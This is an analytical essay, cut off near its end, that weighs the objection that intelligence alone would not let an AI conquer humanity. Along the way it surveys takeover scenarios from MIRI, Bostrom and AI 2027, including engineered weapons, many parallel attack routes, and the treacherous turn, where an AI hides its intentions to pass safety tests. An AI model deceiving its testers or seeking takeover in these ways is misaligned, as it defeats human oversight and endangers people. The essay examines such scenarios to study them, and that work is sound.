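# Does intelligence alone let an agent conquer a less capable group? The magic-genie objection and the replies to it

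## What is claimed, and what does the magic-genie objection deny?

The magic-genie objection challenges one step in the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could overpower humanity. People who fear that outcome hold that a machine far more intelligent than any person would defeat anyone who opposed it, even if nobody today can describe how. Their critics reply that this assumes the machine's powers without explaining them, as a story does with a genie's, and that anyone who predicts a conquest should explain its steps. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) noted that some people in parts of Silicon Valley have long believed in a coming "superintelligence" that outdoes people at almost everything. Among those who hold this belief, the research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for two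 decades, put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments soon intervene forcefully. They give their reasons in *The Problem*.

### The argument and its missing premise

In outline the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI systems may come to exceed human intelligence by a similar margin or a larger one.
3. So AI systems could dominate humans.

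Premises 1 and 2 do not by themselves yield 3. "Because" may mean only that humans needed intelligence, along with hands, speech, large numbers and cumulative culture, which is the name for knowledge and tools that people build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. A fire needs a match, but a match dropped in a wet field lights nothing. To reach 3 the argument needs another premise, which its defenders often leave unspoken:

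(B) A large enough lead in intelligence would let an AI system dominate, given the resources and access it would start with or could get.

The magic-genie objection is directed at B, the bridge from intelligence to power. Many other objections do not concern B. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, cannot build a superintelligence. If he is right, the argument fails at premise 2, and it doesn't matter what such a machine could do. Other critics question premise 1 because they doubt that intelligence is what set humans above gorillas.

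### What the words mean

Intelligence has two senses in this debate. In the cognitive sense, it is skill at reasoning, learning, planning and solving problems, whatever resources the agent holds. In the achievement sense, it is the ability to reach one's goals across many environments. The achievement sense already includes some power, which is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against opposition. A strategist whose enemies lock him in a cell remains as intelligent as before in the cognitive sense but becomes much less intelligent in the achievement sense. B helps predict whether a conquest will happen only if "intelligence" has the cognitive sense, because in the achievement sense B is close to a tautology.

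A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the book *Superintelligence*, defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted by a reader in the comments on Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly*. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he means an AI "better than the best human at every mental task". How far a system can surpass people at a task depends on the task's headroom, meaning how much better than the best humans it is possible to be. Noughts and crosses has none, since any careful child can force a draw. It is much less clear how much headroom there is in persuasion or military strategy, and B depends on headroom in such tasks.

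Takeover means that an agent or group of agents gains lasting control over humanity against its will. A conquered people can go on living, so takeover does not require extinction. Extinction can also happen without hostility. MIRI describes a machine economy that grows so fast that its waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable, although no one intends to kill people.

Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two camps that think superintelligence would confer such an advantage. One expects the first state or company with a superintelligence to gain the advantage while keeping the machine under control, and the other expects the machine to escape control. The only camp that rejects the idea expects AI to replace workers without upsetting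 the military balance. So pessimists are not the only people who accept B, or something near it. But a state that wields a superintelligence also has an army and a treasury, so its victory would be poor evidence of what intelligence does alone.

The argument's conclusion is that AI systems *could* dominate humans, which is a claim about their abilities. Whether they *would* try depends on their goals. Katja Grace, a researcher who set out the argument premise by premise in order to criticise it, separates the two questions in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Her third premise is that superhuman AI systems would be capable of taking control of the future if they had bad goals. She allows that this might happen gradually, as the systems gather resources, or rapidly. The rapid version would not have to involve vastly superhuman intelligence, since systems only slightly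 more intelligent than us might come up with highly destructive ideas.

"Could" is also ambiguous. It can mean only that success is possible, in the sense that anyone who buys a lottery ticket could win. The argument is alarming only if a determined attempt would probably succeed, and MIRI plainly means this stronger sense when it writes that a superintelligence "will be able to destroy us".

### Three strengths of denial

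To deny B can mean three rather different things.

- Weak form: nobody has shown a mechanism, meaning a chain of steps from an ability to an outcome, each open to separate checking. Until somebody does, the conclusion is unproven.
- Middle form: people have proposed mechanisms, and the ones they have proposed do not work.
- Strong form: no amount of intelligence would be enough.

The three forms of the objection justify very different amounts of reassurance. Someone can accept the weak form and still be frightened, because an unproven danger may be real. The middle form is reassuring only to the extent that the list of known routes is complete. Only the strong form would justify ignoring the matter, and it is by far the hardest to defend.

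In 2008, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, coined the name "thinkism" for the idea the objection targets, that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he wrote that an AI smarter than people was very possible by 2045, but that "not much" would happen the next day. He thought enthusiasts had made "a confusion between intelligence and work", because science also needs experiments, and experiments take time. His examples were ageing, cancer and nuclear fusion rather than conquest, so his point applies only to takeovers that depend on new science, and not to a machine that won by persuasion or by breaking into computers. A later Technium post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, gave the milder summary that intelligence "is needed but is not sufficient".

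In his longer 2017 essay, The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly attacked the whole argument, but mostly premise 2. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and that nobody has shown that humans are not already near the maximum. Only the last of his five points, that intelligence is one factor in progress among several, bears on B. He expected many specialised machine minds and no "instant god". Yet he granted at the end that he could be wrong and that the chance of some such scenario is above zero. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but should not govern policy. He therefore judged the scenario improbable, which is a much weaker claim than the strong form.

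Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, made a purer version of the weak complaint in the same year. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, his article in MIT Technology Review, describes an imagined scene in which Isaac Newton is handed an iPhone. Newton cannot work out what it is, so he cannot work out its limits. He has seen it give light without fire and might well expect it to turn lead into gold, but it would not occur to him that it needs charging. Brooks argued that once a future technology is that far beyond us, no claim about it is falsifiable. He replies "That is not an argument" when people tell him that he does not understand how powerful artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of a human mind) will be.

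This seems right as a point about evidence. But the phone in Newton's hand can play films and carry voices across oceans even though he can't explain how. Not knowing how something works doesn't justify calling it either omnipotent or harmless.

In the talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski remarked that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would likewise have to talk people into things. He concluded only that a large gap in intelligence does not guarantee control.

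In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that takeover stories treat intelligence as an "all-powerful, wish-granting potion" of which humans have more than animals and computers will have more than humans. (He and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over the charge in 2026.) Pinker sees intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each of which needs knowledge of its own domain, and a system gets that knowledge by dealing with the world at the world's pace. He also went further than Brooks. Without human cooperation, he wrote, even an AI that wanted power would remain an "impotent brain in a vat", because it could not build its own processors, power supply or robots. This seems to be the strong form of the objection, but its force depends almost entirely on the condition that humans don't cooperate. MIRI expects developers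 to give an AI access to the world as a matter of course, since a sealed-off AI would be of no use to them. Both sides can therefore agree that an intelligent system needs a way to act on the world, but they disagree about how hard it would be to get one.

Brooks and Pinker also argued from the narrowness of the AI of their day. Brooks's example was a program that could label a photograph of people playing Frisbee but could not answer a question about a Frisbee's shape. The leading systems are no longer that narrow, so the objection can't rely on this argument.

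Others have made the same complaint more abstractly. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, described the view he opposed as holding that intelligence approaches omnipotence as it increases without limit, which he did not find at all obvious. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, contrasts two views of intelligence. In one, intelligence is a potential that its owner must turn into results, often painstakingly, in an unforgiving world. In the other, it is a power in itself that can overwhelm superpowers. None of these writers holds the strong form of the objection outright. Kelly comes nearest when he insists that no intelligence could learn how the body works just by reading. But that is a limit on thought without experiments, and an AI might have a laboratory, or people willing to run one.

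### The other genie

"Magic-genie objection" is a label for this family of complaints, though the people who make them speak more often of gods, elixirs and omnipotence. The label can confuse readers because writers on AI had already used the genie to warn about goals. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that a learning machine, "like the djinnee", would be under no obligation to decide as people would wish. Pinker groups that warning with King Midas and the Monkey's Paw, stories in which a wisher gets what he asked for and regrets it. Cegłowski's genie is also the over-literal servant of folklore. The genie in such tales takes wishes too literally and has the power to grant them. The older warning is about the literalness and takes for granted the power, which is the subject of the magic-genie objection. MIRI thinks the wish stories are too optimistic even about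 goals, since developers are nowhere near being able to make an AI pursue any chosen wish, wise or foolish.

### What the other side says

Some of the best-known statements of the opposing view do rather invite the charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, likes to compare humanity to an ant heap on a building site. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes him from an interview: "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper". The comparison explains why a machine might destroy people without hating them, but it assumes that the machine is as far above people as a builder is above ants. Bostrom is more concrete. In a passage that Idle Words reproduces, he imagines nanofactories making nerve gas or tiny homing missiles that "burgeon forth simultaneously from every square meter of the globe". But the passage describes the end of a conquest,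 and a sceptic wants to know how the machine would get that far.

MIRI's current statement comes closer to supplying a mechanism. In outline, fast thought produces science, science produces weapons, and the weapons win. MIRI asks the reader to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week they would do about 190 years of work. They would then win because they had better technology, just as a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one.

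Kelly objects to the step from fast thinking to fast science, and MIRI concedes part of the objection. A car that goes a hundred times faster does not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the store. The two centuries are therefore centuries of thinking, and would yield less finished technology than two centuries of ordinary research. MIRI replies that fast thinkers would work like the designers of space probes, who simulate a great deal and test little, and would favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, on which experiments run quickly. MIRI does not estimate how much delay this would avoid, and the case depends heavily on that amount.

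MIRI also declines to name the route, calling the specifics impossible to predict. It expects a superintelligence to prepare many approaches at once, of which only one need work. A critic like Brooks could object that whoever refutes one route will always be told there are others. Still, having many routes can make success more likely. If *n* independent plans each have a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. MIRI speaks of a hundred possible lines of attack, which at 2% each would give about 87%. But if *p* is zero, adding plans doesn't help. The plans would also hardly be independent, because a failed attempt would put people on their guard, and many plans might need the same scarce thing, such as human helpers or a working factory. So even with many possible routes, one still has to argue that some of them could work.

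MIRI defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Such an AI would beat human armies by definition. Soares defines superintelligence in terms of mental tasks, which doesn't assume military victory, so B still needs an argument under his definition.

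## Is a more intelligent agent more powerful by definition?

MIRI's definition at least mentions military ability explicitly. The assumption is harder to spot when an argument switches to the achievement sense of "intelligence" halfway through, and so moves from intelligence to power without justification. Such an argument might go like this.

1. This AI is more intelligent than any person, because it beats people at mathematics, programming and forecasting.
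2. A more intelligent agent is better at getting what it wants, even when others resist.
3. So this AI would get what it wants even if people resisted.

Both premises sound reasonable, but in different senses of "intelligent". The test scores in premise 1 are evidence of intelligence in the cognitive sense, while premise 2 is close to true by definition in the achievement sense. If the word has the cognitive sense in both premises, premise 2 becomes a claim about how the world works, the same claim as B. If it has the achievement sense in both, premise 1 needs different evidence, because a mathematics test doesn't show that the test-taker can get their way against opposition.

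### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most exact version of the achievement sense is a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later became senior researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that covered human intelligence without being limited to it. They score an agent, written π, as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

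The letter μ stands for an environment, which is anything the agent can act on and that gives it observations and rewards, such as a maze or a stock market. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates it. The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Σ_μ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could generate. An agent gets a high score, Υ(π), by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

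The weights come from Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on making decisions with missing data, supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this formula. The formula is also hard to use, because no program can work out *K* exactly for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) concede that building a practical intelligence test from it is not straightforward, so nobody can simply look up the score of a person or an AI. The formula is useful here because it shows what the achievement sense, carefully stated, includes and leaves out.

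The definition leaves out the agent's position. Every agent enters a given environment at the same point, before it has seen or done anything. Wealth, allies and authority belong to the environment, so if an environment starts one agent on a throne or in a prison cell, it starts every agent there. Similarly, in duplicate bridge, different pairs play the same hands, so their scores reflect skill rather than the luck of the deal. Such scores don't predict who will win a game in which one side holds all the aces.

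The formula also scores each agent separately, so the agents never meet. An agent can have the higher total and still be weak in the environment that matters for conquest. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 2 bits with a weight of 1/4 and a more complex one of 5 bits with a weight of 1/32. Agent X scores 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, for a total of about 0.203. Agent Y scores 0.7 and 0.8, for a total of 0.200. X is more intelligent by the formula, but Y would be the more dangerous agent if the complex environment were the one with armies.

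### The dilemma

So even on the most careful version of the achievement sense, it isn't true by definition that the more intelligent agent wins. To make it true, one would have to measure intelligence by the results an agent gets in the actual world, from its actual position. This usage is fairly common, and it creates a dilemma for anyone defending B.

Imagine a system that solves written problems better than every mathematician, engineer and strategist, and that runs on servers its makers can switch off. If "superintelligent" means able to get its way in the actual world, B is trivially true, but nobody can tell whether this system is superintelligent without knowing whether it could stop its makers from switching it off, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. If the word means better than people at reasoning and planning, the makers can check by giving the system and the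 experts the same problems. But a better score wouldn't tell them whether the system could stop them from switching it off. For that, they need a further premise about how much an agent in this system's position can achieve by reasoning and planning.

The cognitive sense seems clearly the better choice, because it lets people measure a system's intelligence and argue separately about its power. The industry often prefers a definition closer to achievement. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, notes that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly went further, counting AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. A system that passed this test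 would by definition have had a very large effect on the world, but the profits would belong to OpenAI, and the system itself might own nothing.

### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) conceded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

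A defender of Legg and Hutter can reply that Stalin did extremely well in one environment, from one position. Their formula would also score him in mazes, markets and laboratories, and it would score each of his rivals as General Secretary, the post he took up in 1922. There is no reason to think he would come out on top. So the example shows that we can't infer an agent's intelligence from its success in the world, but it doesn't refute the formula. By the same reasoning, the defender can't infer an AI's success in the world from its intelligence, because the AI won't start from an average position either.

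Patel then considers the other sense of intelligence, the ability to handle abstract concepts and rotate shapes in the mind. He says the most powerful people do not have the most of it: "The physicists are not running the world." He guesses that extreme power may correlate with this kind of intelligence even more weakly than with height. Even if data on leaders confirmed this guess, it would prove less than it seems to. Nobody expects a person with an IQ of 70 to become president. When all the contenders are at least fairly able, charisma, ambition and a taste for risk decide who wins. Ability can then look unimportant even though nobody could have competed without it. People also differ from one another far less than a superintelligence would differ from people, so a weak correlation among humans can't show whether a much larger gap would matter a little or a lot.

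In the essay, Patel argues that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, and it gives him a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, mislead our intuitions because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. AI systems are now becoming smarter because developers train them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that skill at these tasks has much to do with power.

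He leaves open the possibility that an AI could have power, and allows that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But "authority and trust" involves both skill and position. Winning people's trust is partly a skill, and a system might be superhumanly good at it, but someone holds an office only while other people continue to recognise it. An AI that was a brilliant politician would still have to get someone to recognise its authority, or act through a person who already had some.

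Patel also thinks that intelligence matters more to groups than to individuals. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he writes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, whereas national IQ is strongly correlated with how well nations do, because smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can coordinate on things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, and does not expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

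If intelligence makes groups powerful, Patel's essay is less comforting than its title suggests, because a large population of AI systems looks more threatening than one clever machine, and an AI can copy itself. A long reply beneath the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes this case, arguing that the abilities needed for a big undertaking are spread across different people. In its examples, a brilliant physicist may be clueless about how society works, and Trump has authority but little idea what physics and technology would let him do with it. The reply argues that an AI could have both a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of near-identical copies could pursue the same goals in ways that people could not prevent.

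The reply addresses one of Patel's points. Copies that share their goals would not need to win one another's trust, which would remove much of the friction that holds human groups back. But Patel was talking about getting other people to collaborate, and a thousand copies that trust each other completely may still have no bank account or office. The reply partly concedes this, because its prediction that such systems will gain control of the physical world depends on people creating them and giving them the opportunity, and that opportunity is part of what B has to account for.

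### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar distinction in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that to understand how AI will affect the world, people should ask about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They describe a step between an AI becoming more capable and humans losing control, in which the capability becomes power. In their view, people who fear superintelligence give up on preventing this step too early because they assume that a capable enough system will become powerful whatever anyone does. Those people therefore focus on giving the system harmless goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on safeguards that keep capable systems from gaining power.

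Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is sound, but it does not refute B, because two distinct things can still go together. A burglar's skill with locks is distinct from his possession of the jewels, but how safe the jewels are depends on both the locks and his skill. B is in effect the claim that, with a large enough lead in skill, the burglar could get past any locks that people are likely to fit. The distinction shows that anyone who holds B has to argue for it.

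### Is intelligence one quantity?

B speaks of a "lead" in intelligence, as if agents could be ranked on a single scale, but Kelly denied that they can. The point came up again in September 2026, when Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate and gave his arguments in writing instead, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). His first argument, as Alexander quotes it, is that doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally an omniscient superintelligence.

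The objection to calling intelligence "a quantity of power" is that intelligence is not a single quantity, and that even if it were, it would not be a quantity of power. The evidence in Alexander's reply mostly concerns the first claim.

Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, beginning with a common-sense argument about successive versions of OpenAI's language model. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, he wrote, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He saw no need for a more philosophical argument. He also criticized Pinker's record of predictions. In 2022 the two had debated whether larger models would stop failing at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander said that they would and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 answered such questions easily. According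 to a Chinese news report on the open letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist"), Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

Alexander's more technical evidence concerns general factors. When psychologists give many people many different mental tests, those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. A single number for each person, which psychologists call *g*, then predicts a good part of all the scores. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is

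*x* = *λg* + *s*

where *λ*, the test's loading, is how strongly that test depends on the general factor, and *s* is whatever is special to that person on that test. If *x* and *g* are in standard units and *s* is unrelated to *g*, then *λ*² is the share of the differences in scores on that test that *g* accounts for.

Alexander writes that researchers have found a structure in rats similar to the one in humans. He also cites work on primates by Reader, Hager and Laland, and a study by MacLean and colleagues that he describes as extending something similar to birds. He thinks that an animal's place on the scale may depend on little more than its number of neurons. For AI he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who in his summary found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in an AI's scores "on any benchmark". That phrase overstates the result, because the 80% describes a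 set of tests taken together, and the share for an individual test can be well above or below it. Still, if every test had the same loading on the factor, that loading would be about 0.89, and a model's rank on one test would be a good guide to its rank on the rest. The research group Epoch AI also combines scores in its Capabilities Index, which Alexander says closely matches people's impressions of which models are better.

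There is good evidence that "more intelligent" means something when comparing AI systems with each other, but the same evidence is weaker support for the claim that intelligence is a quantity like length. *g* ranks the members of a group by how far above or below the group's average they are. It has no natural zero, so it gives no meaning to "a thousand times more intelligent". *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes a related objection to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has written of the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence". That phrase makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which the essay argues nobody has shown. In *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, the writer Richard Hanania suggests that bad objections to *g* have primed people to picture intelligence as one line that runs through every species and on into machines.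 That might explain why people believe in the line, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Alexander's best reply doesn't need the line. In 2017 Garfinkel and colleagues published a parody arguing that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, so "size" is no single quantity. But a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Alexander says that words like "big" are vague at the margin but perfectly clear in extreme cases. More exactly, if X is at least as good as Y in every respect and better in some, X is ahead however one weighs those respects, and no common scale is needed. Alexander claims that GPT-6 stands in this relation to GPT-2. He admits that today's systems are "spiky", better than people at many things and worse at others, but expects continued progress to eventually lift even their weak points above the human level.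 That forecast could fail for some abilities, but it is coherent. The parody seems to me a decisive answer to the complaint that "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

 

### From a general factor to power

The parody does not refute the other objection, that intelligence is not a measure of power. A cruise ship is bigger than its captain in every dimension, but the captain still controls where it goes.

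A general factor supports predictions about abilities that resemble the ones tested. Suppose that skill at winning people's trust had a loading of 0.3. We would then expect a model three standard units above average on the general factor to be only 0.9 units above average at winning trust. With a loading of 0.9, we would expect it to be 2.7 units above. Alexander's examples of what the benchmarks cover are grammar, trivia and software engineering, and we can't tell from these which loading is closer to the truth. He does say that the models with the best scores are also better at "fuzzy" skills, including agency, situational awareness and keeping at a task for a long time, which are closer to what a conqueror would need. If he is right, we have some reason to expect that a system far ahead of people in science would also be a formidable planner. But the factor comes from the models researchers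 have tested so far, and the correlations might be weaker among systems far beyond them.

Even a perfect correlation among abilities would leave out the agent's position, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Soldiers who run fast also tend to climb and carry well, so an army could calculate a general factor of fitness and use it to predict how a recruit would do on an obstacle course, but not whether a fit platoon on foot would beat a tank. The animal evidence has the same limit. Chimpanzees are smarter than ants, as Alexander says, but chimpanzees have never cleared a forest of ants.

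Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, scored the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir". She asked Alexander, "Smarter at what?" He can fairly answer "at everything" if his forecast about the weak points comes true. That would establish the AI's superiority in the cognitive sense, but B would still need an argument. Pinker's November essay opens with the kind of passage that could supply one. It comes from *AI 2027*, the forecast that Alexander co-wrote, and describes an AI that first covers the prairies with factories and then releases biological weapons in the major cities. Whatever its faults, the story lays out steps, and a reader can assess whether each would work.

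## Can we know that a smarter opponent would win without knowing how?

Many people who accept B think they don't have to explain step by step how a superintelligence would win. Their best argument comes from chess. A beginner who plays a world champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of the champion's moves, so perhaps people can be just as sure of losing to a superintelligence. If so, nobody needs the step-by-step explanation that the weak form of the magic-genie objection requires.

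Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in two blog posts on consecutive days in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays chess better than a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays perhaps two games a year and would guess the same next move for either man, so the belief doesn't help him predict moves. But he can still use it to predict that Kasparov will win, which could turn out to be false.

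His everyday example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident that they will arrive. Suppose the trip has ten junctions and he would guess each one correctly one time in three. His chance of guessing the whole route is (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000, but he could still sensibly book the flight.

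### The champion and the imitation

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a mind greater than a human one. He recalled that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains ideas about AI, describes a state of mind named after Vinge, in which we become less sure of what an agent will do and more sure of how things will end.

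As an opponent gets smarter, we become less sure of what it will do. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov at chess, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Yampolskiy (2019) claims to have proved more generally that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. But this doesn't explain why we should become more sure that the smarter opponent would win.

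In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky imagines estimating, for every chess position, the probability that Kasparov would make each legal move. A computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, he would forecast the same probabilities for this imitation as for Kasparov. Yet he would easily beat the imitation, while the real Kasparov, he writes, "would crush me like a bug". If the imitation makes a move he didn't expect, it is probably a blunder produced by chance, whereas an unexpected move from Kasparov is probably a good one that Yudkowsky failed to see, such as a queen sacrifice.

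Arbital uses Deep Blue to explain why. The program plays a move only if it estimates that the move gives it a better chance of winning than any other legal move. So when Deep Blue plays a move that an onlooker thought unlikely, the onlooker learns that a very thorough search rated it above the move they thought best. They can't learn this from the random imitation's odd moves, because the imitation runs no such search.

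A person can assign the same probabilities to two opponents' moves and yet expect one opponent to win and the other to lose. A perfect reasoner couldn't, because it could follow every line of play to the end, so its probabilities for the moves would determine its probability for the result. People can't follow every line, so knowing how an opponent chooses moves gives them information about the result that their guesses about the moves leave out.

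This also answers a reader who objected, on a later "rerun" of *Belief in Intelligence*, that we can't predict a single coin toss either but know that about half of many tosses will come up heads. The odds on each toss tell us the overall result, whereas in chess the same odds on each move are consistent with either a certain defeat or an easy win.

So Yudkowsky's inference is sound, but it requires knowing that the opponent is good at this game. Our failure to predict an opponent's moves is no evidence of its skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI might baffle us because it searches among strategies that humans handle badly, even if it is less competent than a human overall.

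### What makes the prediction safe

Yudkowsky says he must know that the friend driving him wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compares the case to a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches the heating on whenever the room needs it. The comparison is a good one, and it shows that Yudkowsky's list is incomplete. However well a thermostat works, it can keep a room at 20°C only if the heater can supply as much heat as the room loses.

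In chess, we know that the stronger player has the means to win. The rules are fixed, and they allow either side to win from the starting position. Skill would not be enough if they didn't. If Kasparov and a novice each had only a king left, Kasparov could not win, because no sequence of legal moves leads to checkmate. The two sides also start with equal forces, so Kasparov has no disadvantage to overcome. And as the thermostat commenter says, we know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, but his long record shows that he can.

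The record also shows that skill decides who wins at chess, which isn't true of every contest. AI Impacts notes that where events are chaotic, slight uncertainty at the start makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence, so skill can help only a little. For example, nobody could consistently beat other people at calling coin tosses.

Rather little of this carries over to a conflict between an AI and humanity, which would have no fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't upset the board. Defenders of B tend to think that the lack of rules favours the more intelligent side, which has more options and is better at choosing between them. But the lack of rules also gives people extra moves, such as cutting the power, and removes the guarantee that the AI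 has a way to win from where it starts. The two sides would start with unequal forces, and how unequal would depend on what people had already handed over to the AI. Humanity has also never fought a superintelligence, so defenders have to rely on other contests, such as those between humans and animals or between rival armies, and show that each is similar enough to count as evidence.

In chess we also know that the opponent wants to win, but B doesn't depend on knowing what an AI wants, because B is only about what the AI could do if it tried.

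*What is Vingean uncertainty?* goes directly from chess to predicting that a misaligned superintelligence would achieve its goals through actions we can't foresee. But the chess example shows only that we can expect the AI to win, without knowing how, if skill decides the conflict and the AI could win from its starting position. Those two conditions already assume most of what we were supposed to learn from B.

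The example is also a weaker defence against the critics than it looks, because they may only be asking for one way a superintelligence could win. A novice can't predict how Kasparov will win, but can show one way to lose at chess by playing out a short game that ends in checkmate. Vinge's point implies that we can't know which route a superintelligence would take, but someone might still be able to show that at least one exists.

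### Reasons beyond our grasp

The critics' deeper worry is that if people may appeal to methods nobody can imagine, no evidence will count against their claims. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares an argument of Bostrom's with a well-known defence of belief in God. Critics of that belief argue that suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, probably is pointless, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond our grasp, and that we know too little about what is good, and about how goods and evils depend on each other, to conclude that the suffering is pointless.

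In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an unfriendly AI behaves well until it is too strong to stop. He argues that it would have good reason to do this even if developers tested it in a sealed simulation until they were satisfied that it was harmless. Danaher argues that, in both cases, believers contrast our limited minds with a far greater one to deny that people can infer how things are from how they seem.

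This refusal may have unwelcome consequences. Critics of sceptical theism say that a believer who finds a bleeding child in the woods should have no idea whether to help, since for all the believer knows the suffering serves a greater good. Similarly, someone who takes the treacherous turn seriously can't rule out that IBM's Watson or Google's self-driving car is already hiding its intelligence. Danaher says we can either call this absurd, in which case Bostrom should revise or abandon his idea, or accept it and be even more worried than Bostrom, enough to stop AI research altogether. He doesn't choose between these responses, but he thinks people in this debate need to settle their "modal standard", meaning what it takes for a claim about what a superintelligence might do to deserve attention.

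The choice need not be so stark, because evidence can be weak without being worthless. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, that a safe system would pass the tests 99% of the time, and that a dangerous one would pass 90% of the time by hiding its intentions. By Bayes' rule, a pass should lower the developer's estimate from 10% to about 9.2%:

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092

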